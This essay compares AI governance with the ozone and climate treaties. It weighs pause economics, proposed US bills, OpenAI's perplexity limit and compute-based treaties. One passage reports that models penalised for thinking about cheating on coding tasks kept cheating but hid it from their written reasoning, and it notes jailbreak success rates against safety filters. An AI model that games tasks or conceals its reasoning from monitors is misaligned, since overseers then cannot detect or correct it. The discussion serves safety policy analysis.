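Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies doing more to prevent catastrophes, even without giving special weight to distant generations. American agencies have typically valued preventing one death at about $13 million. By that standard, reducing the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $4.4 trillion, because it would prevent an expected 340,000 deaths in the United States. Under the Goldman Sachs forecast, a year's delay would therefore be worth its cost if it reduced the risk by 0.05 percentage points; under Acemoglu's, a reduction of 0.007 points would be enough.

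Suppose a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put that risk at 0.38%, so the delay would reduce it by 0.038 percentage points, enough to justify the lower cost but not the higher one. The median AI expert put the risk at 3%, which would make the delay worth several times even the higher cost. So people could agree on the economics and still disagree about a pause because they disagree about the danger.

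Nobody knows how much a delay would reduce the risk, and the calculation assumes that China would delay too. It also leaves out military advantage, which neither government has put a monetary value on.

People who agree on the odds can also disagree about whether they are worth taking. In 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that raised growth to 10% a year but had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and calculated how long a society should run it. The answer depended mostly on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, a number that is also used to set the discount rate. If that number is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society should stop after less than five years, when the risk has reached about 4%.

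The Montreal Protocol's fund covered poorer countries' extra costs of complying. AI companies would hardly need aid, but displaced workers and countries without a leading developer might ask for a share of the profits. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests taxing the use of AI and investing the money in a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI have called for such a fund. It would spread the gains from AI without paying anyone to slow down.

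### Proposals made in late 2026

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What they would have to do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI founders' limits | AI companies | Stay below shared limits on capability until they can show adequate safeguards | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers under US law | Undergo evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
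| MONITOR Act | Developers under US law | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers under US law | Admit government evaluators and accept liability for unintended harm by their models to third parties | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Support human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Not yet decided |

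None of the three American proposals is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest by allowing the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, models would by then handle tasks 6 to 23 times as long.

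An American law would reach most of the leading AI developers without a treaty, much as the 1978 ban on most CFC sprays reached American deodorant makers, but it would not reach Chinese developers.

Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate the Manchester Compact. Like the UNFCCC in 1992, the compact would start with principles, which both the United States and China may be able to accept. But the G20 works by consensus and Trump opposes strict regulation, so a text that every member accepts may not require much of anyone.

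### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

The proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, is unusual because it would restrict their own product. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit.

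As a measure, they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier in a post covered by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage known as pretraining. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then:

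loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit would bar companies from training models with a perplexity below an agreed number.

This measure has remained useful while many tests have become too easy. Unlike a count of computing power, it also reflects improvements in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR who makes this point, and also quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors where the company stands.

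In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company four days after the founders' post. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but did not think pretraining loss was a good enough basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI data showing that two of the company's models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

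A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also look for better training methods while the limit was in place and use them once it rose.

Companies could cheat as well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every Z in the text. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but a company could find subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether some changes to training count as cheating.

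Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think gaining time is worth the risk of a faster catch-up later. They also think companies could add limits on other kinds of progress once they had a first standard. They would prefer a version that also restricted the search for better algorithms.

The two companies thus agree that the danger justifies slowing down, but they do not agree on how to measure what they would slow. The founders also did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI wants shared rules partly so that careful companies do not fall behind. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". DuPont similarly wanted a treaty that covered its foreign competitors.

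A common limit can also suit whoever is ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for slowing it, and argues that the industry should not police itself. Anthropic has offered some outside checks. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee that work and how the company divides its computing power. But a company can withdraw such an offer, so it does not replace a legal duty.

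### A treaty based on computing power

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, set out a more complete design, which they call a conditional treaty because it would restrict development only if the risks proved unacceptable:

1. Governments agree on a threshold for the computing power that developers use to train a model.
2. Above it, developers must undergo audits of their models, information security and management.
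3. An international network of AI safety institutes, which several governments have already set up, oversees the audits.
4. The institutes can order a developer to pause.

Computing power is practical to regulate because it requires large numbers of physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors can count the chips, and exporters can withhold them, which would be the equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but to stay ahead rather than to enforce a treaty. The threat of withholding chips will weaken as China makes better ones of its own.

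But even supporters of a treaty disagree on the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The lowest would cover a model like OpenAI's GPT-2, trained in 2019, which could barely write a coherent page.

The auditors would also face a hard scientific problem, because tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. Luca Righetti, another researcher covered by the review, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about viruses well but be unable to help a beginner make one. An institute that ordered a pause on such evidence could expect a lawsuit. Other researchers would avoid this problem by making developers prove that a model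 is safe, which might amount to a ban with present methods.

Finke considers how such an agreement would end. Since algorithms keep improving, a cap on computing power would slow progress without stopping it, and governments would eventually want to raise the cap. Companies with money at stake would try to meet whatever condition the treaty set, whether or not the danger had passed. Finke recommends a fixed period while a new organisation works out when development could safely continue. A country could withdraw at four months' notice, because a company has built a leading data centre in about that time.

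Finke also assumes that governments could not shut down each other's data centres. The main penalty for cheating would then be a damaged reputation, as it is under the Paris Agreement.

### Looking for a substitute

Chemists could look for substitutes that kept the useful properties of CFCs without the chlorine. AI researchers have tried building systems with fewer abilities and making powerful systems safer.

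The best argument for narrower systems is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has produced more than 200 million predictions and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it cannot make plans or break into a computer. Some of the medical progress Amodei hopes for might come from such programs. However, general agents earn companies money because they can do many people's jobs, and a collection of narrow programs would not replace these agents.

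In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals and take no actions. However, someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal, and connect the answers to a program that carried them out. The Scientist AI might be more useful as a check on other systems, by estimating whether an agent's next step would cause harm.

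Several methods of making general models safer have turned out to be cheap:

- In 2022, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. This took less than 2% of the computing power of the original training, and people preferred the answers of a small model trained in this way to those of the original, which was over 100 times larger.
- In 2025, Anthropic tested filters that check questions and answers for help with weapons. They reduced the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Claude refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary requests, but running it took 24% more computing power. A later version needed only about 1% more.
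- Also in 2025, OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning and look for cheating on programming tasks. This caught 95% of the cases, compared with 60% when the monitor saw only the actions.

The first method resembles the propellants that were cheaper than CFCs, because it made the product better and companies adopted it without a treaty. The filters are good evidence that a partial substitute exists where the danger is misuse. Their falling cost fits Dugoua's finding that companies did most of the work on CFC substitutes after they had a reason to. But the filters protect only models that stay on a company's own computers, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

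Monitoring comes closest of the three to a remedy for loss of control, but its limits are more serious. When OpenAI penalised models for thinking about cheating, some kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer may therefore have to avoid penalising a model's written reasoning and accept a somewhat less capable or less presentable model.

Critics of the comparison say that an AI's capability is both the product and the hazard. An AI that can find software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and customers pay more for an agent that can work for days without supervision, even though such an agent is harder to control. This objection is convincing for cyberattacks but less so for loss of control, because a very capable system that reliably accepted correction would be at least as useful to its owner as one that did not.

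A chemist can show that HFC-134a contains no chlorine, but no test can yet show that a model has no tendency to resist its owners. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models. That may be true, but without a way to measure the result, a careful developer cannot convince a doubtful government that its model is safe.

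### Ozone, climate and AI compared

| | Ozone, 1987 | Climate, 1997 | Climate now | AI now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | On the mechanism and eventual harm, not on whether global loss had begun | On a "discernible" human influence | Almost complete on the cause, good on the amount of warming | Good on cyberattacks, poor on loss of control |
| Government acceptance | Wide enough for precautions; European producers cited doubts | Wide | Nearly universal except for the United States | Catastrophe is possible, according to 28 countries in 2023; little about how likely |
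| Number of actors | A few chemical companies, many users | Limits for 38 countries | Nearly every country, billions of emitters | About a dozen companies, a few suppliers, chiefly two states |
| Cost against own benefit | Very low: $170 of benefit per dollar for the United States | High: 4 cents of benefit per dollar for the United States | Low for electricity, high for steel, aviation and farming | Disputed, because it depends on the probability of catastrophe |
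| Substitute | Cheap for spray cans, in development for other uses | Expensive | Cheap for electricity and cars | Partial for misuse, unproven for loss of control |
| Enforcement | Trade restrictions | A penalty that countries could avoid | Reports and reviews | No treaty; some national and state laws |

AI resembles ozone in the number of actors and climate in the cost of acting. In the first two rows, AI is behind both ozone and climate, at least on loss of control.

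The institutions for AI are also much weaker than those for climate. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars in climate spending with the few underfunded institutes that work on loss of control over AI. But the climate institutions took decades to build and have not produced agreement on the remedy.

### The two questions applied to AI

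An example with two countries suggests that a treaty might follow if everyone accepted the danger. Suppose that building a very powerful AI brings a country 5 in economic benefits. If only one country builds, it gains another 15 in power, and the other loses 15. In a catastrophe, each loses 1,000, whoever causes it. These numbers are invented to illustrate how belief in the danger changes what each country wants to do.

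| Chance of catastrophe | If the other country stops | If the other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% if one builds, 1.5% if both do | Stop: 0. Build: +10 | Stop: −25. Build: −10 |
| 4% if one builds, 5% if both do | Stop: 0. Build: −20 | Stop: −55. Build: −45 |

In the first row, each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds. Both therefore build and end up at −10, although both would prefer that they had both stopped. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and a treaty would need penalties to survive.

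In the second row, a country that broke an agreement to stop would lose 20, so the agreement is self-enforcing. But if either country expects the other to build, it will build too, so they need a way to reassure each other. Even imperfect reassurance can be enough. With these numbers, stopping is the better choice as long as a country thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that the other is secretly building.

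A government that believed an uncontrolled AI would kill its own citizens would have a selfish reason not to build one. This is more hopeful than the situation with climate, where a country gets only a small part of the benefit of its own emissions cuts.

The nuclear arms race is a warning against overconfidence. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what the weapons could do, but the American plan for international control failed in 1946, and the world had about 70,000 warheads by 1986. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear weapon does not fire itself. Its owner can hope to benefit from it for decades, whereas an AI that escaped control would endanger its owner too.

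If a remedy made AI safe at no cost and without making it less capable, most companies would probably adopt it to protect themselves and their customers, just as countries in the ten-country model make cuts that cost them less than they gain. A treaty would then be needed mainly to deal with people who wanted to cause harm. However, companies would first have to know that the remedy worked, and for loss of control this requires some agreement on what causes the danger.

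### The case that the hazard gap is larger

1. Governments accept expensive limits only if they believe the danger to their own people is serious.
2. Experts disagree about loss of control far more than they do about climate change, and governments have accepted little beyond the possibility.
3. AI has few developers and a concentrated chip supply, so governments could organise a limit fairly easily once they wanted one.
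4. What is mainly missing, therefore, is agreement that the danger is serious.

The climate campaigner supplies much of the second and third premises, noting that climate scientists spent years building a consensus, while AI safety advocates are still building theirs. Other writers' views show the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* accepts that safety measures will eventually be needed, but says the danger is less pressing than alarmists think and that policymakers should spend most of their time on other AI risks. On either view, there is no reason to support a cap on computing power now.

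The public may have a different danger in mind. In an Anthropic survey that the campaigner cites, 64% of respondents were worried about losing jobs to AI and only 27% about AI going rogue. A treaty on loss of control would not address the worry about jobs.

The behaviour of the AI companies is the best evidence against this case. Amodei and Altman have warned about the danger for years, and their companies have kept building more powerful models. They recognised the danger but had no remedy they could adopt without falling behind their competitors. The third premise may also be too optimistic, since the few actors are rivals and the number of developers is likely to grow.

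### The case that the remedy gap is larger

1. The people who run the leading companies already say that AI could be catastrophic.
2. Each would lose business by slowing down alone, and each country would lose power.
3. AI has no proven substitute, and its benefits are larger than those of burning coal instead of using another fuel.
4. Governments accepted climate science decades ago and still did not agree on who should do what.
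5. Closing the hazard gap would therefore leave the bigger obstacle in place.

The article in Resources supports this by drawing on climate policy. It argues that no AI company has an incentive to slow down without federal rules, and that many good policies, such as carbon prices, have gone unused. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists coordination failures among the factors that make every AI risk worse, because they can prevent action "even when everyone agrees on the problem". In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister said governments spend too little on reducing the risk of extinction because much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries share in it without paying.

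Dahlgren argues in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that the public has heard the alarm about both problems, and that political will is now scarcer than technical solutions. That is easier to believe for climate, where solar panels are already on sale, than for AI. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic could detect a misaligned model suggest that important parts of the technical remedy for AI are still missing.

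The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Company heads don't speak for governments, and a person can say that a catastrophe is possible without expecting one. Racing ahead may be reasonable for a country if the risk is 0.1%, but it would be close to suicidal at 20%. Governments' inaction on a vague warning is weak evidence of what they would do if they were convinced. The comparison with climate has a similar weakness, because evidence that an American AI could escape would give the United States a much stronger selfish reason to act than evidence of global warming does.

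### The case that the gaps move together

1. The more serious a government thinks a danger is, the more it will pay to avoid it.
2. People who dislike a remedy become less willing to believe in the danger, as Campbell and Kay found for climate change.
3. For AI, the tests that would show how dangerous a model is are largely the same tests that would show whether its developer had made it safe.
4. Progress on either gap should therefore help to close the other.

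Finke comes closest to stating the first premise for AI. He assumes that governments more convinced of the danger would care less about sovereignty and perfect verification, and cites the countries that accepted international inspections because they feared nuclear war. This fits the two-country example, in which a higher risk made an agreement workable even with a good chance of cheating. But the treaty he cites imposes inspections mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The great powers, which would matter most for AI, accepted much less intrusion into their own arsenals.

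The third premise has no real equivalent in climate policy. Temperature records can show that the planet is warming, but not whether Germany has met its target. A good test for AI misalignment would show sceptics whether the danger was real, and it would also let careful companies prove that their models were safe and give inspectors something to enforce. Righetti has suggested first identifying the evidence that would convince policymakers, then designing tests to produce it, such as a trial of whether AI can help beginners make a biological weapon.

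Climate is the main counterexample, since governments went from binding targets to voluntary ones as the science became firmer. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* describes decades of step-by-step work, during which solar power became cheaper than coal. That suggests the remedy can become much cheaper, and change what countries do, without any new agreement about the danger. The gaps are probably closely linked only where a country expects to suffer from its own inaction. That is true of loss of control over AI and was true of CFCs in the United States, but is only slightly true of greenhouse gases.

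### How the answer depends on the danger

For cyberattacks, there is fairly strong evidence that the remedy gap is larger. Experts already agree that AI can find and exploit software flaws, but no one has a way to remove that ability without also taking it away from defenders.

Biological weapons are a mixed case. Companies already use cheap safeguards, though they have not settled how large the danger is. A treaty would probably stall over published model weights. Filters do not work on these, and a ban would be expensive for the companies and countries that rely on them.

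For loss of control, the hazard gap seems larger now. Governments that doubt the danger have no reason to accept a limit, and researchers who disagree about the cause cannot agree on whether a safety method has removed it. This view is tentative, because no government has yet had to choose between averting a danger it fully believed in and keeping a lead over its rivals. If the United States and China both came to expect a catastrophe and kept racing anyway, the remedy gap would turn out to have been larger.
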